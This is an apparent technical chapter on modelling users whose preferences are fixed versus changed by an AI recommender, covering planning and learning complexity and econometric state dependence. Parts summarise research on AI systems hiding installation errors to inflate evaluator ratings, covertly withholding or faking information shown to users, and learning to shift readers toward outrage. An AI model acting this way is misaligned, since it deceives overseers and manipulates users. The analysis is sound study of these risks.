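So far, the type has been separate from the variable that changes. A designer can also rewrite the changing preference as a constant type by fixing the outcome of every chance event in advance.

In the ten-item example, each outrage item had a 0.5 chance of permanently turning a calm reader into an outrage reader. Suppose instead that every reader arrives with a hidden number $N$ and prefers outrage once they have seen $N$ outrage items. The 20% who already prefer outrage have $N=0$. Among the others, half have $N=1$, a quarter have $N=2$, an eighth have $N=3$, and so on. Each reader's $N$ stays fixed while the count of outrage items they have seen changes, and the assistant knows that count because it chose the items.

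The two models give the same probability to every sequence of responses under every policy, so always showing outrage still earns the most and still converts almost everyone. But the second model has a fixed type, so the invariance proof applies to it. The proof shows that no policy can change how many outrage items a reader would need to see to be converted. The assistant can still convert the reader by showing that many items.

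This works for any finite model of changing preferences. One can always write the next preference as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is a random number that doesn't depend on the agent's action. Let the type be $\theta=(s_0,u_0,u_1,\dots,u_{H-2})$, so that nature draws all of these numbers before the first step. The type is then constant, and the current preference is a function of the type and the actions so far. In effect the type has become a complete list of how this person would respond to every possible treatment.

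### A constant reward function

Carroll and colleagues prove a related result about rewards. Any DR-MDP with an objective $U(\xi)$ has exactly the same optimal policies as some ordinary MDP with a single unchanging reward function. Here $U(\xi)$ assigns a score to each complete trajectory $\xi$ of states, cognitive states and actions.

The model's state contains the whole history, including all the person's past cognitive states. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the agent receives $U(\xi)$. Every trajectory gets the same total as before, so every policy gets the same expected score. Some objectives need less of the history: for real-time reward, the only cognitive state that the model's state has to include is the current one.

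The construction makes the standard of evaluation constant, but it doesn't produce a fixed type, because the person's cognitive state can still change in this MDP. Someone must also choose the standard first. In the ten-item example, real-time reward and initial reward give two different MDPs with different best plans. Both have an unchanging reward function, and the construction gives no basis for choosing between them.

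Carroll and colleagues make the same point in reply to a natural objection to the DR-MDP, that one could just add changing preferences to the state and use a single reward function that depends on them. They consider two readings of this proposal. If the preference held at each step evaluates that step, the proposal is real-time reward, with all its influence incentives. That choice is also somewhat arbitrary, because each transition contains the person's next cognitive state as well as the present one. If the proposal instead leaves open which preference evaluates which step, the designer still has to decide. Writing a separate $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state at least lets a designer ask how someone who has not been manipulated would judge a future in which they have been manipulated and are happy about it.

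A stronger version of the objection holds that each person has one true reward function, and that preferences only seem to change because of bias, mood or missing information. If so, there is a correct $U(\xi)$, and we would only need to apply the reduction. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, but their main reply is that nobody could determine it. A learning method would have to correct for every bias in people's feedback, or people would have to give feedback from an ideal state of mind that they can't reach. I think their main reply matters most in practice, because even someone who believes in true preferences has to work with estimates that change as the person changes.

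The mathematics doesn't always determine which standard to use, either, as the retold version of Bob's story showed. In that version, a tired woman called Diana doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudge once it has energized her. Suppose we think the uninfluenced Bob and the energized Diana should have the final say. If a model starts at random with either Bob or Diana, any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure will treat at least one of them wrongly.

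### Stable tastes in economics

Economists had a similar argument decades earlier. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to explain behavior without assuming that tastes change or differ much between people. One of their examples is music. People who listen to a lot of it tend to enjoy it more later, which looks like a change in taste. In Stigler and Becker's account, the listener has a constant utility function $U(M,Z)$, where $M$ is music appreciation and $Z$ stands for everything else. The listener produces appreciation from listening time $t$ and a stock of skill $S$:

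$$M=f(t,S).$$

Past listening builds up $S$, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to, but the taste for appreciation stays the same. Becker later developed the idea in *Accounting for Tastes* and called it personal capital.

In the rewritten news model, $S$ corresponds to the count of outrage items. The reader's type and the reward function stay fixed, but exposure changes how much utility the reader gets from an outrage item. An assistant that maximizes this fixed utility function builds up the reader's capital for outrage, just as it converted the reader in the original model.

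Carroll and colleagues cite two interpretations of the stable-taste position. The position may be that preferences really are stable, or that explanations with stable preferences are simpler and therefore better. The news example gives some support to the second, since no record of clicks could distinguish the two descriptions of the reader. But a constant utility function is a problem when deciding whom a system should serve, because it removes any disagreement between the earlier and later reader. The later reader is just better equipped to enjoy outrage, so using the model means adopting real-time reward without an argument for it.

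Pollak (1978), in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, criticized Stigler and Becker's position and kept the description they wanted to avoid, in which tastes themselves respond to economic life. He and Michael Wachter had earlier objected that a production function makes sense when one can observe and measure its output, as with meals or clean laundry. But nobody can measure music appreciation separately from how much the listener likes the music, so they argued that the supposed production function is really a utility function and the model confuses tastes with technology. The same complaint applies to $N$. It's a good variable for predicting clicks, but calling it the reader's "preference" would conceal the change that most people would want to know about.

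### Misleading people whose preferences stay constant

Even if a person's preferences are constant under any reasonable description, an agent may be able to change what the person believes or reports.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which this problem does not arise. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on "static reward parameters" $\theta$. Nature draws $\theta$ at the start, and only the human sees it. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. Knowing $\theta$ helps the robot because its reward is the human's actual reward, and a mistaken belief about $\theta$ would only make it choose worse.

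The human also has a reason to shape the robot's belief. In one example, $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta=0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. So the human makes one of each, losing 0.02 on the first items but gaining 4.1 on the robot's. This communication helps both players, and the robot has nothing about the world to hide because the human sees everything.

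Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the human sees only part of it. They assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward function, who compares pairs of an AI system's trajectories as in ordinary RLHF. The evaluator sees observations $\vec o$, forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about what actually happened, and tends to prefer the trajectory with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these judgments as if they were about what happened. With deterministic observations, it therefore learns the return

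$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s'),$$

where $\vec o$ is what the evaluator sees when $\vec s$ occurs and $G$ is the true return. The system is trained to do things that look good to the evaluator.

In their main example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at $-5$, and a failure with a hidden error at $-6$, since a hidden error is harder to fix. A log with no error message could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator considers these equally likely, it rates the log at $-3$. The agent then scores better by hiding its failures than by showing them, although the evaluator likes hidden failures least. This holds as long as the evaluator, seeing no error message, thinks the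 probability of a hidden failure is below five sixths. The evaluator's preferences stay the same throughout, and only its belief about what happened is wrong.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system, compared with a reference policy, increases the evaluator's average overestimation of its results and gets a higher learned return. In *overjustification*, the system reduces the evaluator's underestimation but gets a lower true return. For example, an agent might print a long log that the user doesn't want, because a silent success would look like no attempt. Lang and colleagues prove that, when observations are deterministic, a policy that is optimal for the learned return but not for the true one must show at least one of these faults compared with any truly optimal policy that is suboptimal for the learned return.

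Modeling the evaluator's beliefs correctly can help. In four small simulated cases where standard RLHF failed, a version given these beliefs found the truly optimal policy in three. In the fourth, the learned policy still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's comparisons could not reveal how much they minded the suppression. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, an assumption Lang and colleagues regard as unrealistic.

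### Hiding information for the user's benefit

The system in that example maximizes the wrong objective, but an incentive to mislead can remain even when human and AI share the same reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a model that extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to a world that both players see only in part. The human's reward parameters are still static. An action *interferes* with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal.

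An assistant may interfere to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software. If it can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The user sees fewer versions but makes a better choice, and a user who knows this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. When interference is defined in a wider sense that takes the assistant's whole policy into account, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. The assistant also has no need to remove anything if it has no private information, or if it can communicate freely and be understood.

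A second motive comes directly from the constant type. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers, both with ordinary processors, and the assistant wants to know whether the user would prefer one with graphics processors for later jobs. It makes one of the computers look as if it has graphics processors and watches which one the user picks. In the fixed-type models discussed earlier, an agent could give up some reward now for information about the user. Here it gets the information by showing the user a false choice. The incentive disappears if the user and assistant can talk, or if the user deliberately uses the choice as a signal, though Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to signal this way.

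The third motive is to reduce human error. A command has two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which reveals which setting is better and by how much, or a summary that reveals only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of noisy choice, in which people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With the summary, the user compares an expected 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98% of the time. With the manual, the user chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1. The user gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

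In simulations with five products, the human and the assistant had different information about them. The best number to hide depended on how randomly the human chose and on the assistant's private information. When the human chose almost at random, the reward was highest if the assistant hid all but one product, in effect making the choice itself. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the reward.

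Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, probabilities. Most users of real assistants don't know the policy. All this interference serves the user's own preferences, but it can be covert, which is one of the things people object to in manipulation, and the model has no term for that objection.

### What a constant type guarantees

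Let $\theta$ be a person's constant type and $h_t$ everything that has happened up to step $t$, including the agent's actions and any chance events. Let $y_t$ be some other fact about the person, such as their mood, their current taste, their belief about an installation or the answer they give when asked. In general,

$$y_t=g(\theta,h_t).$$

The invariance proof also covers $y_t$ if $g$ depends only on $\theta$. If $g$ also depends on a part of the history that the agent can affect, the proof does not cover $y_t$, and the objective determines whether the agent has an incentive to change it. A constant type therefore rules out only incentives to change what the designer included in the type.

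## What the two kinds of model cost to plan with and to learn

Designers often assume fixed types for practical reasons unrelated to manipulation. A model with a few constant types tends to take less computation to plan with, and can be far easier to learn from data, than one where the agent's actions change a hidden preference. The size of these advantages depends mainly on the number of types and how easily the agent can tell them apart.

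### Planning with a known model

If the designer already knows every probability in the model, the only remaining task is to compute the best policy. For an ordinary MDP, a computer can do this in time polynomial in the size of the model. For a POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PSPACE-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

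Exact planning is still PSPACE-hard when the hidden variable is constant, as in LMDPs, as Kwon and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that defined these models. It is just as hard if the designer wants the best result for the worst-served type instead of the best average, according to the survey of known results in Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*.

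The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. With two kinds of item and two possible responses, the news assistant can see about a million different histories in ten items, and the best next item may depend on which one occurred. Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, note that even storing a policy that depends on the history can take exponential space. The original news example is much easier because preferences are constant. The order of the evidence doesn't matter, so the million histories lead to only 11 different beliefs. If preferences can change, the designer can't merge histories in this way.

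When exact planning is too expensive, the designer can settle for a good approximation. A belief over $M$ types consists of $M$ probabilities that add up to one, so it has $M-1$ free dimensions. Point-based value iteration, a standard POMDP method, computes good actions for a sample of beliefs and treats other beliefs like their neighbors. If the sampled beliefs are $\epsilon_d$ apart, Kwon and colleagues give the loss in total reward as at most about $\epsilon_d H^2$, and the running time as

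$$O\!\left(\epsilon_d^{-O(M)}\,HSA\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of observed states and actions. The loss contains $H^2$ because the method can make a small error at each of $H$ steps, and each error can affect the reward at every later step.

For a session of ten items, a spacing of 0.01 limits the loss to about one click. Ignoring constants, that takes 100 sampled beliefs for two types and 100 million for five. A longer session needs a finer spacing, but for a fixed number of types the running time still grows only polynomially with $H$.

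This calculation depends on how many values the hidden variable can take, not on whether it stays constant. A preference state with two values also has a one-dimensional belief, so the method works about as well for readers whom outrage items can convert. Fixed types reduce the computation needed for approximate planning only when they let the designer use fewer hidden values, and they can also require more. In the rewritten news model, each reader has a constant $N$, the number of outrage items needed to convert them. This gives 11 distinguishable types over ten items, while the original model has two preference states.

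A fixed hidden variable makes a bigger difference for some tasks without a time limit. A Rabin objective specifies which states an agent should visit infinitely often and which it should eventually stop visiting. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024) shows that an algorithm using polynomial memory can decide whether some policy achieves such an objective with probability one in every member of a finite set of MDPs. The corresponding question for general POMDPs is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

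### Why similar types are expensive to learn

A designer rarely knows the probabilities in advance, so the agent has to learn them from many sessions. Kwon and colleagues constructed an LMDP in which the number of sessions needed grows exponentially with the number of types.

Their construction works like a combination lock. Suppose a recommender serves five equally common types of user and chooses one of 20 items at each of the five steps in a session. Only type 1 buys, and only after seeing the right five items in the right order. At each of the first four steps, one of the remaining types leaves. If the item is right, a type other than type 1 leaves. If it is wrong, type 1 leaves in that type's place, and the type that stayed then responds exactly as type 1 would have, except that it never buys.

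Whatever the recommender shows, another fifth of the original users leaves after each of these steps, and it can't observe which users left. Four right items followed by a wrong one therefore produce the same data as five wrong items, so the recommender can't find the right sequence one item at a time. It has to try most of the $20^5$, or 3.2 million, possible sequences.

Kwon and colleagues' abstract gives the general lower bound as order $(SA)^M$ episodes, which is also 3.2 million when $SA=20$ and $M=5$. The theorem they prove is somewhat weaker. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best expected reward, an agent may need on the order of

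$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. For the same numbers this is $1{,}024/\epsilon^2$, or about 100,000 episodes for $\epsilon=0.1$, up to a constant factor. Both expressions grow exponentially with the number of types, but neither grows exponentially with the length of a session.

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023) report in *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* that the exponential bound holds even when all types share the same transition probabilities. So although types of user often differ only in what they like, that alone doesn't make users easier to learn about than combination locks.

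### What makes types learnable

Suppose the recommender receives each user's type after the session, perhaps from an exit survey. It can then use only the type-1 sessions to find which first item makes those users stay, before searching for the second. This takes at most 100 sessions with type-1 users, or about 500 sessions in all, instead of millions.

For LMDPs in general, the 2021 paper bounds the regret of an algorithm that is told the type after each episode. Total regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order $HS\sqrt{MAHK}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero as $K$ grows. The number of types, $M$, now appears under a square root instead of as an exponent. Zhou and colleagues later removed almost all dependence on episode length when the total reward per episode is at most 1, and proved that some dependence on the number of types is unavoidable.

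A hint at the start of the session, such as a sign-up questionnaire, helps too. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues assume that the hint distinguishes any two beliefs about the user's type at least slightly. Their algorithm then avoids exponential dependence on the number of types, but its regret over $K$ sessions grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt K$. For a million sessions, ignoring other factors, these are 10,000 and 1,000. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case without that exponential dependence.

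The agent can also manage without labels or hints if the types behave differently enough. In the strictest version of this condition, any two types differ by at least $\delta$ in the probabilities of what happens next, in every state and for every action. For calm and outrage readers $\delta$ is 0.8, because they click on any item with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse. The 2021 paper needed further assumptions in addition to this one. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, dropped most of them and found that the session has to last about

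$$H\approx\frac{\log(M/\epsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

steps. With much shorter sessions, no algorithm can learn every such model from a polynomial number of episodes. With somewhat longer ones, theirs can. By then, the agent has seen enough to identify the type with an error probability of at most about $\epsilon$. For five types and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula gives about 10 steps at $\delta=0.8$ but about 620 at $\delta=0.1$, again up to a constant.

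The weather report from the earlier example violates this condition because both types click on it equally often. Chen and colleagues have a version that requires separation only under an optimal policy, but it also requires a known exploration policy that can be used to distinguish the types.

Separation between types helps less with planning than with learning. Approximating the best achievable reward is NP-hard even when the model is known and its types are well separated. Chen and colleagues' planning algorithm works out a response to every possible history in the opening steps, then guesses the type and acts as if the guess were certain. This takes time roughly $(SA)^{2\log(M/\epsilon)/\delta^2}$, and a longer session doesn't reduce it.

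An assistant needs hundreds of items to tell similar user types apart, but the longer it interacts with someone, the less plausible it is that the person's preferences stay constant.

A more general result covers types that are similar but few. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithm that learns any LMDP from a polynomial number of episodes when the number of types is constant. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and looks for a policy on which two of them make different predictions. It then collects new data by joining pieces of such policies, sometimes with a random action in between, and discards the models that no longer fit. It stops when the remaining models agree closely enough.

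The exponent in their bound on the number of sessions is $2M-1$, so the bound still grows exponentially with the number of types. Even for two types, it includes a factor of $H^{23}$. With ten items per session, that factor is $10^{23}$, far more sessions than any company will have. The result answers a theoretical question, and practical systems still depend on labels or on types that are easy to distinguish.

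### Learning how preferences respond

If actions can change preferences, the designer must also estimate how they do. With five preference states and 20 items, this adds 400 probabilities, one for each combination of an item and a move from one state to another. A fixed-type model sets all of them to zero in advance.

In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to learn a general POMDP grows as $A^H$, while for fixed types it grows as $A^M$. The exponent can be the session length $H$ even when the hidden preference has only two values. Suppose every user starts out interested, and at each of ten steps exactly one of 20 items keeps them interested, while any other ends their interest for good. Interested and uninterested users respond identically until the end, when those who are still interested subscribe. The recommender then has to search among $20^{10}$ sequences, about 10 trillion.

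Learning is much easier when people's behavior soon reveals what they want. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) restates an earlier result that if $m$ steps of actions and observations are enough to distinguish the hidden states, an algorithm can learn from a number of samples polynomial in the number of hidden states, the horizon and $A^m$. In the news example, $m$ is small because a few clicks are enough to distinguish calm readers from outrage readers.

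The agent also needs data in which its actions varied enough. Suppose the previous news assistant showed outrage items only to readers who already liked them. Its records then contain almost nothing about what those items do to calm readers, however many millions of sessions they cover. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues measure this kind of gap with a *coverage coefficient*. In the simplest case, an ordinary MDP, it is the largest ratio

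$$\max_{s,a,t}\frac{\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\text{new policy})}{\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\text{old policy})}.$$

If the new policy would show outrage to calm readers and the old one never did, the ratio is infinite, and the old data give no guarantee about the new policy. When part of the state is hidden, covering single steps is not enough. For $M$ fixed types, the data must cover combinations of up to $2M-1$ steps.

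For changing hidden states, *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) gives a guarantee for learning from one long run, provided that the run sufficiently explores every short sequence of actions and observations. To ensure this, it assumes that responses are noisy enough that every observation has some minimum probability in every hidden state. It also assumes that every hidden state can follow every other with some minimum probability, whatever the agent does, so that a single long run is representative. The second assumption fails if calm readers, once converted, can never become calm again.

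It may also be hard to tell from records whether a user changed or was misjudged. But even with ideal statistical methods, a designer can't find out how many calm readers convert unless someone shows them outrage items. A designer who assumes fixed types doesn't have to run that experiment or put readers at risk, but also never learns how many would convert.

### When preferences change slowly

When a preference changes slowly, it is easier to track, but learning how to influence it is harder. If a hidden state rarely changes, the last response is good evidence of the current state, and *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) uses this evidence to choose the next action. However, each action also changes the state very little, so its long-run effect is easy to miss.

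Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, study this problem in recommenders. They cite experiments which found that changing the quality and number of advertisements altered, over several months, people's tendency to click, and that more varied YouTube recommendations had similarly slow effects on engagement. A policy's influence on a user can play out over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. They describe influencing the user's hidden state, for example by creating new interests, as one of the main promises of reinforcement learning for recommenders.

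Their illustrative model has two kinds of item, chocolate and kale. The hidden state is the user's satisfaction with the recommender, a number between 0 and 1, and not the user's preference. Average engagement is 8 times satisfaction for chocolate and 2 times satisfaction for kale. At any given level of satisfaction, chocolate gets four times as much immediate engagement as kale, but it gradually lowers satisfaction, while kale raises it. With their settings, a user who sees only chocolate ends up with a satisfaction of about 0.08 and gives 0.6 units of engagement per item, compared with about 0.92 and 1.8 units for a user who sees only kale. The best policy shows kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate when it is high.

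To find this policy, the system has to compare the long-run values of the two items at each level of satisfaction. These values are close, because a single item changes little and the system can switch at the next step. If the system's estimates can each be wrong by more than half the difference, it may choose the wrong item. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the satisfaction reading, the estimated values became almost indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction. More data would not necessarily help, since part of the error comes from summarizing the user's history imperfectly.

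Their main remedy is to make the system repeat each choice several times before it can switch. Five chocolates in a row have a larger effect than one, so the difference in value grows relative to the error. In their simulations, repetition nearly doubled performance when the system gave the most weight to the future. Repetition reduces performance little if the user changes slowly, because the best item now is probably still the best a few steps later. A small penalty for switching also helped, though less.

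The same problem can hide an incentive to influence preferences. Suppose the news assistant has 1,000 items to show a reader known to be calm, and each outrage item has only a 0.1% chance of converting the reader permanently. As in the ten-item example, a match earns 1 point from a calm reader and 3 from an outrage reader. Showing only calm items earns 1,000 points. Showing one outrage item first raises the average total by about 1 point, but the assistant loses a point on 999 readers in 1,000 and gains almost 2,000 on the remaining one. If the assistant tries this on 500 readers, there is a 61% chance that none converts. It would then estimate that outrage items only lose points.

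If the assistant has to show 100 outrage items in a row before it can switch, about 48 of 500 readers convert, and the average gain is 86 points per reader. The best policy is to keep trying to convert a reader for about 500 items before giving up. This policy converts 39% of calm readers and gains about 213 points. A planner that knows all the probabilities but has fewer than 500 items left would never try to convert a reader.

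Even if a trained system leaves people's preferences alone, its objective may still reward changing them. The system may have planned over too short a horizon, or its learning method may have been too weak to detect the reward. Either limitation can protect users for a while, but it also prevents the system from learning about slow benefits, such as those of kale. If an engineer added repetition to the news assistant to raise engagement, the assistant could learn to show hundreds of outrage items to each calm reader it used to leave alone, even with the same objective and the same readers.

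## Telling different users from changing users in data

People who clicked on outrage items last month are more likely than others to click on them this month. They may have preferred outrage all along, or last month's items may have created that preference. A company that wants to know whether its assistant influences readers has to tell these explanations apart, often using only click data.

Economists have the same problem with unemployment. People who were out of work in the past are more likely to be out of work later, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two possible reasons. Unemployment may change a person's preferences, wages or options, so that they later behave differently from an otherwise identical person who kept a job. Heckman calls this *true state dependence*. Alternatively, people may differ from the start in ways that researchers can't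 measure, and past unemployment is only a sign of who is prone to it. This heterogeneity produces *spurious state dependence*. A program that keeps people in work for a year has lasting benefits only if unemployment itself does lasting harm.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means the event happens. In a fixed-type model, each person's urn has its own mix of colors and every ball goes back after a draw, so past draws help predict the next one only because they reveal the mix. If everyone starts with the same urn and each red draw adds more red balls, experience changes the odds. If chance replaces some of the balls after every draw, whatever color was drawn, the urn changes by exogenous drift. In all three cases, someone who has just drawn red is more likely than others to draw red again.

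Heckman applied this to married women in an American panel survey, which interviews the same people year after year. Among women who were 45 to 59 in 1968, about 80% worked in all of the first three years or in none of them. In a statistical model that ignored unmeasured differences between the women, recent work experience had a coefficient of 1.46 as a predictor of current work. When the model allowed for such differences, the coefficient fell to 0.136. In the version Heckman prefers, it is about 0.27, less than a fifth of the original. For women aged 30 to 44, allowing for unmeasured differences removed the evidence that recent experience mattered.

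In the preferred version, the unmeasured differences drift over time. They are strongly correlated from one year to the next and less so over longer gaps. Heckman separates this drift from the effect of experience by assuming that past work does not cause the unmeasured differences, an assumption the data could not test. If past work does cause them, part of what looks like drift is an effect of experience.

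Finding true state dependence also doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. In Heckman's preliminary estimate, 49% of the effect of experience came from higher wages, which make work more attractive even to someone whose tastes haven't changed.

### How a fixed-type model describes a converted reader

Suppose the news assistant shows a new reader three outrage items, and the reader ignores the first and clicks on the next two. The starting proportion (20% prefer outrage) and the click rates (0.9 and 0.1) are those of the original example. If preferences never change, the two possible explanations have probabilities

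$$\begin{aligned}\text{always outrage:}\quad & 0.2\times0.1\times0.9\times0.9=0.0162,\\ \text{always calm:}\quad & 0.8\times0.9\times0.1\times0.1=0.0072.\end{aligned}$$

The probability that the reader preferred outrage from the start is therefore $0.0162/0.0234$, or 69%.

Now suppose that each outrage item converts a calm reader with probability 0.5, after the reader has clicked or ignored it. The figure for readers who always preferred outrage is still 0.0162. A reader who started calm could have converted after the first item, converted after the second, or still been calm at the third. Adding these up gives

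$$0.8\times0.9\times(\underbrace{0.5\times0.9\times0.9}_{\text{after the first}}+\underbrace{0.5\times0.1\times0.5\times0.9}_{\text{after the second}}+\underbrace{0.5\times0.1\times0.5\times0.1}_{\text{still calm}})=0.3096.$$

The probability that the reader preferred outrage from the start is now $0.0162/(0.0162+0.3096)$, or about 5%.

Under both models, the reader probably preferred outrage by the third item (69% with fixed types and 99% with conversion), so an assistant using either would show outrage next. Under the fixed-type model, the reader probably preferred outrage from the start and happened to skip the first item, whereas under the conversion model, the assistant almost certainly created that preference. A fixed-type model attributes any preference the assistant creates to the reader's original type, and further clicks make this error worse. If the reader clicks on a fourth outrage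 item, the estimated probability that they preferred outrage from the start rises to 95% under the fixed-type model but stays at 5% under the conversion model.

The same thing happens to estimates of the whole audience. If the assistant shows three outrage items to everyone and the items convert readers at this rate, 20% of readers prefer outrage when they see the first item, 60% when they see the second and 80% when they see the third. A designer who assumes fixed types and estimates the proportion from the overall click rate gets the average, 53%, and would conclude that the original figure of 20% was too low.

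### What long records can show

The reader's clicks are also evidence about which model is right. This record has a probability of 0.326 under the model with conversion and 0.023 under the fixed-type model. The difference comes from the order of the responses. Among readers who click on exactly two of three outrage items, a fixed-type model predicts that each item is equally likely to be the one they ignore, while the model with conversion predicts that 85% ignore the first item and 6% ignore the third.

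Adding more types doesn't explain this pattern as long as each type clicks at a constant rate, because the order of clicks then never matters. But a new type that clicks on about half of all outrage items would help to match the total number of clicks, which could hide the problem from a designer who checks only totals. A designer who checks the order could add a type of "slow starters", who ignore the first item of a session and become more active later. If every reader in the records saw only outrage items, this type could fit the data as well as conversion does. It would still give wrong predictions for a new policy. It would predict that slow starters click on an outrage item in third place even if the first two items were calm, when in fact these readers convert only after seeing outrage.

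Even when the order of clicks shows that readers changed, it may not show that the assistant changed them, because exogenous drift can also fit the same records. If an election converts calm readers at the same rate as the outrage items did, every sequence of responses to outrage items has the same probability as before.

Some kinds of change don't even affect the order. Take an urn with one red and one black ball, and suppose each draw adds another ball of the color drawn. The chance of red is 1/2 at first and 2/3 after one red draw. Now take people whose urns never change, but whose proportion of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a random person the chance of red is again 1/2 at first and 2/3 after one red draw. In both cases, any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $r$ reds has the probability

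$$\frac{r!\,(n-r)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

No record of draws is enough to distinguish these two populations, however long it is and however many people it covers. If people's tastes grow with use in this way, passive observation can't tell them apart from people who always had different tastes. In Heckman's version, by contrast, black draws add nothing, and this asymmetry shows up in the order of the draws.

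Another problem with records of real people is that they start partway through a person's history. A reader's first logged session is rarely their first contact with outrage, and a shopper's first recorded purchase depends on earlier, unrecorded ones. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that simple ways of handling this starting point can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by as much as a factor of 2 to 2.5. The bias is likely even when the records are fairly long.

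Researchers can still learn a good deal from panels if they consider several explanations together. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied why shoppers tend to buy the same brand of packaged goods again. They allowed for wide differences in taste between households, and still found that a past purchase made another more likely. Temporary changes in taste that last from one shopping trip to the next didn't explain the effect either. They then tested whether a purchase changes the shopper's preference for the brand, which they call loyalty, or whether shoppers stay with a brand because looking for alternatives takes effort or because they have learned how good it is. The data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning.

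This result is the closest of these economic results to the changing preference state of a POMDP. It depends on whether the researchers modeled differences between households well enough, and a study with a different design reached a different conclusion about another product.

### Changing what people see

Telling the two urn populations apart requires an intervention. A researcher can make randomly chosen people experience a red draw that they did not choose. Their later draws will contain more red if experience changes their urns, and will be unaffected if people only have different urns to begin with. Adding a red ball directly to some people's urns would not help, because it changes the urns without testing whether experience does.

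Levine and Seiler say the ideal experiment on brand choice would randomly assign some customers to switch brands. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (2022) uses hurricanes as a substitute. Before a hurricane, demand for bottled water rises sharply, some brands run out, and households buy brands they would not normally choose. If buying a brand creates a preference for it, some of these households should stay with the new one. Instead, purchases returned to their earlier path immediately after the hurricane, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that past purchases had no effect. The usual approach, which relies on price changes over time, gives a different answer.

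A short emergency may be too little exposure to change a preference, and few people have strong feelings about bottled water. In the dissertation that includes the hurricane study, Levine (2023) reports that past behavior strongly affected where people shopped for groceries and drove the consumption of addictive products to varying extents. So a result for one product is weak evidence about another, and even weaker evidence about news.

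A company that runs a recommender can do the experiment directly. Suppose the news assistant randomly shows each new reader either a calm item or an outrage item first, and then shows everyone an outrage item. The table gives the chance of a click on that second item, with the same conversion rate of 0.5 for the election and for the outrage items.

| | First item calm | First item outrage |
|---|---|---|
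| Preferences never change | 26% | 26% |
| An election changes them | 58% | 58% |
| Outrage items change them | 26% | 58% |

The comparison between columns isolates influence, and random assignment ensures that the two groups start with similar preferences. The comparison doesn't show how long the influence lasts. A click one item later might reflect a passing mood, so the company would have to test both groups again after some weeks. To measure the effect of a whole policy, it has to assign readers to different policies for months and then show everyone the same items. Otherwise, a difference in clicks may only reflect what each group was shown. The advertising experiments that Mladenov and colleagues cite found effects that took months to appear.

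Weak influence also takes a lot of data to detect. If an outrage item converts only 0.1% of calm readers, the difference between the columns shrinks to about 0.06 percentage points, and the company would need roughly seven million readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

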